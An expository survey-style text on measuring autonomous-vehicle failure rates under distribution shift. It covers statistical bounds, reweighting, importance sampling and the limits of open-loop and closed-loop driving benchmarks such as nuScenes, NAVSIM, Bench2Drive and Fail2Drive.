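A measured failure rate belongs to the conditions in which testers measured it. One way to limit the damage from a distribution shift uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If P describes the test conditions and Q the new ones, "the car fails" is one such event, so its probability can't differ by more than the distance:

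failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + distance between P and Q

This assumes that the car still fails in the same scenarios and that only their frequencies have changed. If the measured rate is one in a million and the distance is 0.01, the bound is 0.010001, or about 1%, which is 10,000 times the measured rate. The car's failure rate would reach this bound if 1% of its driving moved to a situation in which it always fails, such as a new type of roadworks.

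Most shifts do not reach this worst case. The quiet and busy districts in the example differ by a distance of 0.009, so the bound allows up to 9,050 failures per million scenarios in the busy district, but the actual number is 230. The bound is valid but too loose to be much use when the acceptable failure rate is tiny.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a related bound for learned classifiers. The bound includes twice the total variation distance and a term for changes in the correct answers. They note that finite samples do not allow an accurate estimate of this distance for arbitrary distributions, so they offer a narrower measure that includes only differences a given class of classifiers could detect. Researchers can estimate this measure from samples, but even with a million samples from each set of conditions and the simplest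 class to which the formula applies, the allowance for sampling error alone is more than two percentage points. That may be acceptable for sorting product reviews, one of their applications, but it is more than 20,000 times a failure rate of one in a million.

Real road tests show how large the distance can be. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, trained a classifier to tell which of two sets of road-test recordings a scenario came from, while the driving software stayed the same. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 53.3% of the time when the sets came from different weeks in one region, and 66.5% when they came from different regions in the same week. The distance is at least twice the excess over 50%, or about 0.07 between weeks and 0.33 between regions. So even with a measured failure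 rate of zero, the bound could be no lower than about 7% for a new week and 33% for a new region.

### Reweighting old results

Testers can often do better by reweighting. They multiply each old result by a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the scenario is under the new conditions divided by how probable it was under the old ones:

failure rate under Q = average over P of [Q(x)/P(x)] × I(x)

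Suppose the imaginary car has driven a million scenarios in the quiet district and failed 50 times, including 20 failures with pedestrians. Pedestrians step out ten times as often in the busy district, so those 20 failures count as 200. The other 30 hardly change. This gives the correct total of 230 failures per million scenarios in the busy district, without any tests there.

Reweighting doesn't work for situations the car never encountered. If it has never driven in snow, P(x) is zero for every snowy scenario, so the ratio is undefined and there are no results to multiply. A few samples are not much better, because if one recorded snowy scenario has to represent 10,000, a single pass or fail decides the estimate. Lu and colleagues show that reweighting reduces the overall error only when the bias it removes outweighs the random variation it adds, and they cap their weights to control that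 variation.

In a trial on real road data, they reweighted results from one period to predict those of two later periods, and both predictions were within 1% of the true values. However, they were predicting uncomfortable driving, which is presumably much more common than crashes, and the shifts between weeks were mild. When the shift is large, their method stops without producing a correction.

Reweighting also assumes that the recorded features capture everything relevant to failure. If the tyres have worn since the test and nobody recorded their condition, the same scenario now has a different outcome. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of when software should decline to make a prediction, finds that reweighting on input features does not correct for this kind of change. In its experiments, fresh labelled data restored precision after a modest change, but only by roughly halving the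 share of cases the software answered.

Another approach adds expert judgement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven without failure in winter and must now drive in summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident from the start that the failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this minimum to 89.9%, about as much as 120 extra summer scenarios would.

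Old evidence therefore keeps some value, in this case about an eighth of its original weight, and the benefit levels off as more of it accumulates. The calculation depends on the belief that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. An operator moving from summer to winter could not honestly claim that, and a move to worse conditions is the more worrying case.

### Average risk and the worst case

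All of these estimates are averages over conditions that were not chosen to cause failures, but an attacker looks for the worst case. A failure that would occur once in a billion ordinary scenarios hardly affects θ, and random testing would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who knows of it and can bring about the scenario can still cause the failure on every attempt.

If attacks occur in a fraction a of scenarios and succeed with probability s, the overall failure rate is:

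(1 − a) × θ + a × s

If θ is one in a million, attacks occur in one of every 10,000 scenarios (a), and half of them succeed (s), the total risk is about 51 in a million, nearly all of it from attacks. Ordinary mileage gives no information about s, and a could be learned only by observing actual attackers.

The 3/N rule is of limited use against deliberate attacks. If a car withstands 220 independent attempts with one method of attack, the rule puts an upper limit of 1.4% on that method's success rate. The limit does not apply to other methods, and a competent attacker would switch to one of those.

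### Importance sampling and the search for rare failures

Testers can deliberately look for failures, as an attacker does, if they correct for it afterwards. In importance sampling, they run dangerous scenarios more often than these occur in traffic and give each of those results a smaller weight. The weight is again the likelihood ratio, but here the testers choose the test distribution in advance.

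In the quiet district, a pedestrian steps out in 0.1% of scenarios, and the car fails in 2% of those. Observing 96 such failures in ordinary driving would take 4.8 million scenarios. If the testers run only pedestrian scenarios, they need 4,800, a thousandth as many, and they weight each result by 0.001. The estimate depends on the 0.1% being correct. If the true share is 0.2%, the risk is twice the estimate. As with reweighting, the estimate leaves out failures in situations that the testers never run. When the tests take place in a simulator, the estimate also depends on how well the simulator reproduces real risk.

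Testers often do not know where the failures are. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied a simulated car that crosses a four-way junction while a second car approaches from one of four directions. The tested car follows a fixed path and controls only its acceleration, using noisy measurements of the other car's position and speed. To find out how often the noise leads to a collision, they first ran simulations at random, which took three weeks on a computer cluster:

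| Second car comes from | Simulations | Collisions | Collisions per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | 1.45 |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | 21.7 |
| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | 92.5 |
| North | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | 757 |

A tester who ran a million simulations of the southern case would have a 23% chance of seeing no collision. These rates do not describe real cars, because Wang and colleagues set the noise level high enough to produce a reasonable number of failures. The table also shows that the failures that are hardest to find are not necessarily the most important. If the second car came from each direction equally often, the northern case would account for 87% of collisions and the southern case for less than 0.2%.

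They then trained a generative model to produce measurement errors that cause collisions. The model generates sequences of errors, the simulator runs them, and the next round of training uses the 10% of runs in which the two cars came closest. The smallest gap between the cars, a safety margin, therefore guides the search even before any collision has occurred.

After about 16 hours of training for the southern case, 21% of the model's proposals caused a collision. At that rate, 1,028 collisions would take about 4,800 simulations, not counting those used in training. An older technique, the cross-entropy method, found no collisions in the southern case, probably because it models failures with a simple bell-shaped distribution. In the other three cases, between 0.5% and 1.6% of the new model's proposals caused a collision, and the cross-entropy method did better in the northern case.

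The 21% measures how efficient the search is. It is about 147,000 times the actual collision rate in that scenario, and turning it into a risk estimate would require the likelihood ratio of every proposal. A search can also miss whole groups of failures. The model scored 0.80 in the southern case but only 0.43 in the western one on a 0-to-1 measure of how much of the variety among randomly found collisions it reproduced. Wang and colleagues could calculate those scores only because they had already found more than a thousand collisions per case by brute force, which is usually impractical when testing a full driving system.

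## Tests on recorded driving data

Unlike mileage, scenario tests and searches for failures, open-loop tests do not need the system to drive, either on the road or in a simulator. By 2023 they were the common way to compare end-to-end models on nuScenes. Researchers gave a model the sensor data from one moment, asked for the car's path over the next three seconds, and measured the average distance between that path and the human driver's. This average displacement error is not a safety margin, since a plan one metre closer to an oncoming lorry than the human's path scores the same as a plan one metre further away. Using it to compare models meant assuming that a model whose plans resemble a human's will also drive like a human.

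### A planner without cameras

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that receives no camera or lidar data. Its input is 21 numbers that encode the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. A small three-layer neural network uses these to predict six future positions and headings. The paper compares this planner with VAD, an end-to-end model that uses cameras as well as the car's own motion.

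| Planner and input | Average displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD, with cameras | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| Small network, past positions only | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| Acceleration added | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| Velocity added | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| Command added | 0.29 m | 0.19% |

With all its inputs, the small network had an error about 20% lower than VAD's. VAD had a lower collision rate, but the difference was two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision check was also crude, dividing the road into squares half a metre wide. At that resolution, it counted collisions on the human drivers' own paths in about 2% of samples, although the drivers had hit nothing.

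Later the same year, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the past positions came from a human driver and so might reveal part of the answer. When they removed those positions, the network still had an error of 0.35 m. Even a rule that holds speed and direction constant had an error of 0.83 m, lower than VAD's 1.25 m when VAD had cameras but no information about the car's own motion.

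They then altered the inputs of the full VAD model. They used a finer grid to check for collisions and also measured how often a plan crosses the edge of the road.

| Change to VAD's input | Average displacement error | Collision rate | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Simulated snow | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
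| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images VAD detected nothing, yet its displacement error rose by only 9 cm. Simulated snow had nearly the same effect, so the small generalization gap in snow mostly reflects how little the plan depended on the images. Anyone studying distribution shift on nuScenes who looked only at displacement could mistake that gap for robustness. Road-edge crossings are more informative, rising by half when the images are blank, but a plan to stand still almost never crosses an edge and so gets the best result in the table.

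### Why the car's own motion is enough

Over three seconds, a car's path depends mostly on how it is already moving:

distance = speed × time + ½ × acceleration × time²

A car moving at a constant 10 m/s travels 30 m in three seconds. If it is accelerating at a constant 0.5 m/s² from that speed, a forecast based on speed alone falls 2.25 m short, and including the acceleration makes the forecast exact. Most nuScenes recordings involve little more than such simple motion, because about three quarters of the data are straight driving.

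The car's recorded motion also reflects the human driver's reaction to the scene. In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 15 m/s with a stopped vehicle 40 m ahead. Once the human driver brakes at 6 m/s², a network without cameras can predict from speed and deceleration that the car will stop within 18.75 m, and so match the human path without any information about the obstacle. Its predictions are badly wrong only in the few frames just before the braking starts, out of about 40 that nuScenes scores in a 20-second scene. If the network were driving, it would have no human braking to copy, so it would continue at 15 m/s and hit the vehicle 2.7 seconds later.

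The turn command reveals more of the path that the planner is supposed to predict. nuScenes has no official planning task, so researchers derived the command from the recording. If the human driver moved more than 2 m to the left within the next three seconds, the command was "turn left".

Averaging over so many easy scenes can make useful information look harmful. Li and colleagues added map recognition to their own simple camera-based planner. Its collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but on straight roads it rose from 0.40% to 0.91%. Turns made up only 13% of the evaluation data, so the overall rate rose. A team relying on the average would have removed map recognition, leaving the planner nearly three times as likely to collide on turns.

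Zhai and colleagues could not distinguish the two kinds of planner by their scores, but this does not prove that camera-based models drive badly. They call their own network an impractical toy and expect planners with perception to be much safer.

### Why good plans can lead to bad driving

nuPlan makes the problem easier to study because it gives the same planner an open-loop and a closed-loop score, each out of 100. The results below are from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, with reactive traffic in the closed-loop test.

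| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for following traffic | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a small network that ignores other road users | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 rule-based options and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| Replay of the human recording | 100 | 80 |

Open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree partly because open-loop scoring penalizes valid alternatives to the human driver's path. In one scene, the Intelligent Driver Model took a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road. It still got a low open-loop score, because the benchmark counts distance from the human's path as error. PDM-Open took the human's lane and scored well, but drifted off the road in the closed-loop test.

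The car drifts because the planner's errors compound. If a planner always aims one degree too far left of the car's current heading, a single three-second plan at 10 m/s ends only half a metre off course. In a closed-loop test with a new plan every half second and no correction, the car is 1.8 m off course after three seconds and 6.8 m after six. Giving a version of PDM-Open the car's past motion raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but cut its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. This is probably because the past motion in the closed-loop test is the network's own, so continuing it repeats earlier mistakes.

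The third reason is that recorded traffic does not react. If a plan cuts closely in front of another car, that car continues as recorded and the plan may pass the test. On the road, the other driver might brake or swerve into someone else, as Wang and colleagues point out in their study of NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Recordings can also overrate an overly cautious planner, which avoids everyone in a four-second test but could wait indefinitely for a gap in live traffic. Simulating other vehicles' reactions does not fully solve the problem. The replayed human driving in the table scores 94 when the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion, but 80 when they follow a formula.

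Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that nuPlan's reactive test may favour the Intelligent Driver Model planner because the surrounding traffic uses a similar rule. The advantage seems small, since the planner scores 76 with replayed traffic and 77 with reactive traffic. Guan and colleagues point out that closed-loop results also depend on the controller, the simulator's physics and chance.

### Harder scenes in NAVSIM

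In response to the 2023 critiques, NAVSIM's developers removed easy scenes and replaced displacement with the PDM Score. The filtering lowered the score of a car that held its speed and direction from 79 out of 100 to 22, while the human drivers' score rose from 91 to 95. They also took the turn command from the road map, so the command no longer reveals what the human did next.

Perception now clearly improves the score. *NAVSIM* reports 65.6 for a network that receives only the car's own motion and the driving command, and 83.8 for a camera-only version of the TransFuser model. The first network still scores uncomfortably high for a planner that cannot detect anything, and it avoids at-fault collisions in 93% of scenes.

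To test whether the PDM Score predicts closed-loop results, the developers ran 151 planners on 396 nuPlan scenarios. For each of the five types of planner, the PDM Score tracked nuPlan's closed-loop score better than a displacement-based score did. Agreement improved when they shortened the closed-loop simulation from 15 seconds to 4, but switching to reactive traffic made little difference. This suggests that compounding errors cause more of the disagreement than the lack of reactions from other traffic, at least with traffic as simple as nuPlan's. However, some of the agreement arises because the PDM Score is a reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score.

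### Pseudo-simulation

NAVSIM v2 uses a two-stage method that Cao and colleagues call pseudo-simulation. The second stage tests recovery from errors with views that they render before testing from a three-dimensional reconstruction of each recorded scene. The viewpoints are 0.5 m apart across the road and 5 m apart along it, and they cover the range a car could reach in four seconds by accelerating or braking at up to 4 m/s².

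How much each view counts depends on its distance from the point where the simulated car ends up after following the system's first plan:

weight = exp(−distance² / (2 × 0.1))

The test then divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. Suppose distances are in metres and the car ends level with one row of views, 0.1 m from the nearest. The next two views are 0.4 m and 0.6 m away, and the three views get 60%, 28% and 10% of the weight. If the system's new plan scores 1 from the nearest view, 0.5 from the next and 0 from all the others, its second-stage score is 0.74. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores, so if the first plan scored 0.9, the final score is 0.67.

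The grid is coarse in the direction of travel, so a car can end up as far as 2.5 m from the nearest row of views. Because the weights always add up to 1, the test then scores recovery entirely from places the car did not reach.

Cao and colleagues compared the method with eight-second closed-loop simulations in nuPlan, using 83 planners. The scores had a correlation of 0.89, against 0.83 for a test with only the first stage. Adding the second stage therefore raised the share of variation in closed-loop scores explained by the test from about 70% to 80%. The method required 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in a closed-loop run. However, the 83 planners are variants of only five types, and all receive exact object positions. The comparison therefore supports the choice of positions and weights but does not test the rendered images.

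A separate experiment tested the images with the camera-only TransFuser. On an extended version of the PDM Score, the model scored 62.3 with real images and 61.0 with rendered images from the same positions, so rendering lowered the score only slightly. From the displaced positions, the score fell to 44.2. Some of that drop may come from the traffic, since the displaced views show the scene four seconds later, but the model recognized the road and vehicles almost as well as before. It mainly had trouble planning from places where a human driver would not have been.

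The time-to-collision check partly shows how safety margins change. On the benchmark's leaderboard in March 2026, the same TransFuser passed this check in 95.1% of the original views and 75.6% of the rendered ones. The pass rate of DrivoR, a much stronger model, fell from 98.6% to 90.5%. A sideways displacement of at most 2 m, along with the later traffic, widened the gap between the two models from 3.5 points to about 15. Models with similar pass rates on the human driver's path can therefore differ greatly in how quickly they lose their safety margin.

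### NAVSIM compared with Bench2Drive

nuPlan's simulator is a close relative of NAVSIM, so agreement with a different simulator would be stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 models and found eight with both a PDM Score and a Bench2Drive Driving Score.

| Model | PDM Score | Rank | Driving Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 |
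| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, around 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Its formula uses the difference d between each model's two ranks:

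rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

SafeDrive moves two places, which adds 4 to the sum of squared rank differences. Four other models move one place each, so the sum is 8. With eight models, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 48/504 = 0.905, which matches the published 0.90.

Displacement error does far worse and is almost useless for ranking the seven models tested. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between it and the Driving Score, where −1 would be ideal because a low error should go with a high score. But the seven pairs of values they print give a correlation of −0.14.

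The correlation of 0.90 is imprecise because it comes from only eight models. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.55 to 0.98. Much of the agreement also comes from the three models that rank lowest on both lists. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.60. Driving Scores vary by about five points between runs of the same model, which is more than the difference between several neighbouring models in the table.

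Adding more models may also lower the rank correlation. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists both scores for three further models: AutoVLA (89.1 and 78.84), DriveDPO (90.0 and 62.02) and EvaDrive (94.9 and 64.96). With these included, the correlation drops to 0.63, largely because EvaDrive has the highest PDM Score of the eleven but only the seventh-highest Driving Score. This is a rough check because the three additions may include models whose two results came from different configurations, which Wang and colleagues excluded.

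The components of the PDM Score differ in how well they predict the Driving Score. Progress has a rank correlation of 0.83 with it, time-to-collision 0.59 and the collision check only 0.45. The eight models' scores on the collision check are close together, between 97.8 and 99.5, so its low correlation does not show that avoiding collisions matters little in closed-loop driving. The correlation also depends heavily on SafeDrive, which has the best collision result but a mediocre Driving Score. Without SafeDrive, it rises to 0.67.

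Multiplying progress by the road-boundary check also gives 0.90, which is more worrying for safety margins because that formula ignores both collisions and time-to-collision. The PDM Score may help a developer guess which model will do well on Bench2Drive, but these data give almost no information about which model stays further from a crash.

Both scores also multiply penalties for safety violations by a term that rewards progress, so a model that makes good progress without hitting anything will do well on both. Newer models tend to have larger networks and better training, which would raise both scores even if the tests measured different skills. At least one of the eight, Hydra-MDP, was trained to predict the components of the PDM Score. Because each benchmark has its own training data, the comparison normally involves one design trained separately for each benchmark, rather than a single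 trained model tested on both.

Both benchmarks test models on the kinds of scenes found in the models' training data, with no deliberate distribution shift. The correlation of 0.90 between their scores therefore does not show whether the models would rank in the same order in snow, in an unfamiliar city or under adversarial attack.

### Faults in the closed-loop yardstick

Judging open-loop scores against Bench2Drive assumes that Bench2Drive's own scores are sound. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found a fault in the benchmark's default controller, the software that turns a planned path into steering. Under certain conditions, the controller steers towards the next point on the official route instead of following the model's plan. In some scenarios it does so in more than half of all frames. This can hide a model's steering errors or cancel a swerve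 around an obstacle.

They switched this behaviour off and repeated the test on ten routes. UniAD's Driving Score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). A dummy driver that ignores all sensors, travels at 5 m/s and steers towards the route points scored 48.57, within five points of both models' original scores. So closed-loop testing has a similar problem to nuScenes.

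UniAD already has the lowest Driving Score of the eight models in the comparison with NAVSIM, so correcting its score alone would not change the rank correlation. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not test the other seven, and correcting those scores could easily change the models' order. The researchers consider scores from the default controller not comparable because the fault affects models so unevenly.

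### Weighting errors by uncertainty

Displacement measures might do better if they gave more weight to the moments that matter. An error of half a metre is harmless on an empty road and may cause a crash at a busy junction. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, use the model's own uncertainty to find such moments. They run the model several times on the same input, each time with random parts of the network switched off. If the outputs vary widely, the model is uncertain, and any error it makes there counts for more:

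weighted error = average over frames of (variance^γ × error)

The full measure adds up several kinds of error, each with its own fitted weight. Suppose a recording has 90 easy frames with a variance of 0.1 and 10 hard frames with a variance of 1, and γ is 1. Planner A has an error of 0.1 on easy frames and 0.5 on hard frames, while Planner B has an error of 0.2 on easy frames and 0.1 on hard frames. A has the lower plain average error (0.14 against 0.19), but B has the lower weighted average (0.028 against 0.059) because it handles the hard frames better.

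Aich and colleagues tested this on 82 versions of TransFuser, which drove 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. Two measures from earlier research, which count only steering errors above a threshold, had correlations of 0.56 and 0.22 with the Driving Score. The best existing measure reached 0.61 and the weighted error 0.69. The PDM Score also correlated less well than the weighted error, and less well than it had in nuPlan. Using several separately trained networks to estimate uncertainty raised the correlation to 0.80 but required more computation.

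A correlation of 0.69 accounts for less than half of the variation in Driving Score. Many of the 82 versions are the same network at different stages of training or with some of its connections disabled, so they vary less than 82 separate networks would. Because the method uses fitted weights, its advantage needs to be checked on models that weren't used to fit them.

The variance can come from a model other than the one under test. When Aich and colleagues took it from one fixed model for all 82 versions, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long they had trained that model. The weights therefore seem to reflect how difficult a frame is more than a particular planner's uncertainty. This is useful when the recordings contain the difficult situation, but an error gets little or no weight if that situation is missing or if the model is wrong and its outputs barely vary.

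They also ran trials with two small vehicles. Indoors, on a level floor under constant lighting, a wheeled robot had to deal with traffic lights and moving toys. The uncertainty-weighted error in steering and throttle correlated most strongly with all five measures of actual driving. Outdoors, a modified radio-controlled car drove through a pedestrian plaza with uneven paving, five turns and three people crossing. There, the weighted error best predicted whether the car completed its route, but the unweighted error predicted the Driving Score better. Neither Aich and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues have compared their measures with the driving of a full-size car.

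## Simulator tests under changed conditions

In a closed-loop simulator, researchers can drive a route under ordinary conditions, then repeat it with something changed, such as the weather, an object in the road or the car's response to steering. The drop in score is a generalization gap. How much researchers can learn from it depends on what they changed and how much else changed with it.

### Noise and weather added to camera images

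The easiest change to make is to the camera image. Software adds noise, blur, fog or snow to each frame before the driving model receives it, without changing the simulated road. Most tools offer five severity levels.

These levels have no physical unit, so fog at level 3 does not correspond to any visibility in metres. For *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026), three assessors independently judged the point at which a person could no longer tell from the image how to drive. The researchers set the top level just below that point and divided the range into five equal steps. A person could therefore still drive from an image on which a system fails at level 5. The levels also do not necessarily reflect how bad an image is for a machine. In *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of driving clips with 12 types of corruption, an automatic estimate of camera health averaged 0.39 for sensor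 noise at level 1, 0.52 at level 3 and 0.46 at level 5.

PerturbationDrive has 38 static effects in eight groups, from noise, blur and weather to distorted geometry and altered colours, as well as moving effects such as raindrops that stick to the lens and slide down it. A drop can cover the same part of the view for a full second, while random noise may hide an obstacle in one frame but not the next. In the earlier braking example, a one-second delay was enough to cause a collision. Another variant alters only the pixels that the network relies on most, making it closer to an optimized image attack.

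In its simplest closed-loop mode, the tool applies an image effect at the lowest intensity and raises it until the car fails. The level at failure is a crude safety margin, expressed in image quality instead of metres. To rank the effects by strength, Leonhard and colleagues tested 49 of them at five levels on ten roads, for a total of 2,450 runs. Every run used DAVE-2, a small lane-keeping network, so the ranking may not hold for a model with several cameras or lidar.

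*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested five larger models on ten Bench2Drive routes. The models drove the routes first with clean images and then with random pixel noise at level 5. The third run kept the same noise and added test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts some of its own parameters as it drives.

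| Model | Driving Score: clean | Noise | Noise, adapted | Routes with a collision: clean | Noise | Noise, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

SparseDriveV2 had the highest Driving Score of the eight models in the comparison with NAVSIM, but noise cut its score in half. TCP-traj lost only 4% of its score, though it had collided on six of the ten routes even with clean images.

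Adaptation raised all five scores, but the evidence that it caused the gains is weak. Four of the gains are between 3.9 and 5.6 points, about as much as scores vary between runs even on the full benchmark. When Fang and colleagues had results for several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted score, which favours the method.

The method changes only scale and offset values in certain layers, about 0.01% of all parameters. (The paper's text gives 0.11%, but its parameter counts work out to a tenth of that.) One training signal rewards confident detections. The other compares the position the model planned a moment ago with the position the car has now reached, and the software keeps a change only if it reduces the difference. In recorded data, a human driver produced the car's motion, so this comparison supplies some information about good driving. In a closed-loop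 test, the car follows the model's own plan, so a bad plan carried out accurately leaves no difference to correct.

Adaptation also undermines any statistical limit on the failure rate, since the system no longer stays the same from test to test.

On NAVSIM, the same level of noise reduced the PDM Scores of seven models by 1.0 to 13.5 points. With clean images, DiffusionDrive and GoalFlow passed the time-to-collision check at nearly the same rate, in 94.8% and 93.9% of scenes. With noisy images, DiffusionDrive's rate fell to 80.0% and GoalFlow's to 92.9%.

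### Matched routes in Fail2Drive

Unlike tests that add image noise, *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) changes the traffic situation and keeps the surroundings the same. The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes in Town 13, a CARLA map that covers 100 km². One route in each pair has a standard CARLA situation or no special situation. The other has the same road, starting points, traffic and destination, with one deliberate change. The changes belong to 17 new scenario classes in four categories, and the rules forbid training on them.

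| Category | Examples | Correct response | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Roadworks in another lane, a crowd on the pavement | Drive on | −4% |
| Visual, longitudinal | An animal crossing, a partly covered stop sign | Slow down or stop | −7% |
| Visual, lateral | A car parked at an odd angle, roadworks without the usual sign | Steer around it | −34% |
| Behavioural | A fully blocked road, pedestrians walking in the lane | Wait or follow slowly | −54% |

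The last column covers the four models that did best on the ordinary routes. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the Driving Score and the Success Rate:

combined score = 2 × Driving Score × Success Rate / (Driving Score + Success Rate)

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models with three random seeds each. To check that the routes were solvable, they also ran an expert, a rule-based driver that receives exact object positions from the simulator. The relative change in success rate, by the formula that *BLUE* (2026), a later paper on a driving model, gives for the benchmark, is:

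relative change = 100 × (changed − ordinary) / ordinary

| Model | Success on ordinary routes | Success on changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
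| Expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The learned models' success rates fell by 22.8% on average (15 percentage points), while the expert's fell by 1.8%. PlanT 2.0 led on the ordinary routes and SimLingo came second, but on the changed routes TransFuser++ overtook both and SimLingo dropped to fourth.

PlanT 2.0 had the largest fall even though it too receives exact object positions from the simulator. Poor perception therefore can't be the whole explanation.

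### Blocked roads and a printed wall

In one scenario class, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road. The car should stop and wait until the simulator removes the obstacle after 60 seconds. The combined score fell by 69.5% for PlanT 2.0 and by 26.7% for TransFuser++, the only model with lidar. In one run, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in its way, planned to continue at full speed and hit it.

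Another class puts a large wall across the road, and in four of its five cases the wall carries a full-size picture of a road. The combined scores of all four strong models fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it. The picture can't explain every failure, because a combined score of zero means the models also failed the fifth case. TransFuser++ also did not react, although it uses lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

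The roadworks scenarios show more precisely which objects the models depend on. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero and SimLingo from 76 to 56. When they removed the cones but kept the sign, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero. The models seem to have learned to change lanes in response to particular CARLA objects rather than learning a general rule that an occupied lane is impassable.

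Some of the lost points do not reflect dangerous driving. With certain stickers or snow on stop signs, SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% because it stopped too far from the line. However, SimLingo collided in 87% of runs where pedestrians walked along the road. Without the pedestrians, its combined score had been 98.5.

### What the matching isolates

The road and traffic are the same within each pair, so a harder junction or a busier street can't explain the lower score. The roadworks pairs also isolate the effect of a single cue.

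The paired routes are less closely matched in the behavioural category. A blocked road, for example, is paired with an empty one where the car only has to keep its lane. All four behavioural classes add a hazard that the ordinary route lacks, so the 54% fall reflects a harder task as well as an unfamiliar one. The expert's results do not separate these effects, because the expert's designers extended its rules to cover the new situations. The results show that the routes can be completed, but not that a competent driver would find both routes in a pair equally easy.

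Comparing matched routes also misses any weakness that affects both. Orion has a Driving Score of 77.8 on Bench2Drive but only 53.0 on Fail2Drive's ordinary routes. The deliberate changes lower its score by only 1.8 more points. Measured by relative change, Orion looks like the most robust of the seven models, although it successfully completes fewer than half of the changed routes.

The researchers chose the situations for being unfamiliar, so the 22.8% does not estimate how much performance would fall on real roads. Each class also has only about six pairs.

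Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road, and they do not claim that their results transfer to real vehicles. Calling it necessary seems reasonable for models trained in CARLA, but a model trained on real roads might fail in the simulator because the images are artificial and still stop at a real roadblock.

### New cities and imprecise control

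*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners trained on nuPlan, without retraining them, in new cities. The test used 1,182 scenarios from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. Like nuPlan's own tests, it involved no camera images.

The scenarios come from drone footage, which captures everyone in the area from above. With footage recorded from a car, a simulated car that leaves the recorded path may enter space that seems empty only because the recording car's view was blocked.

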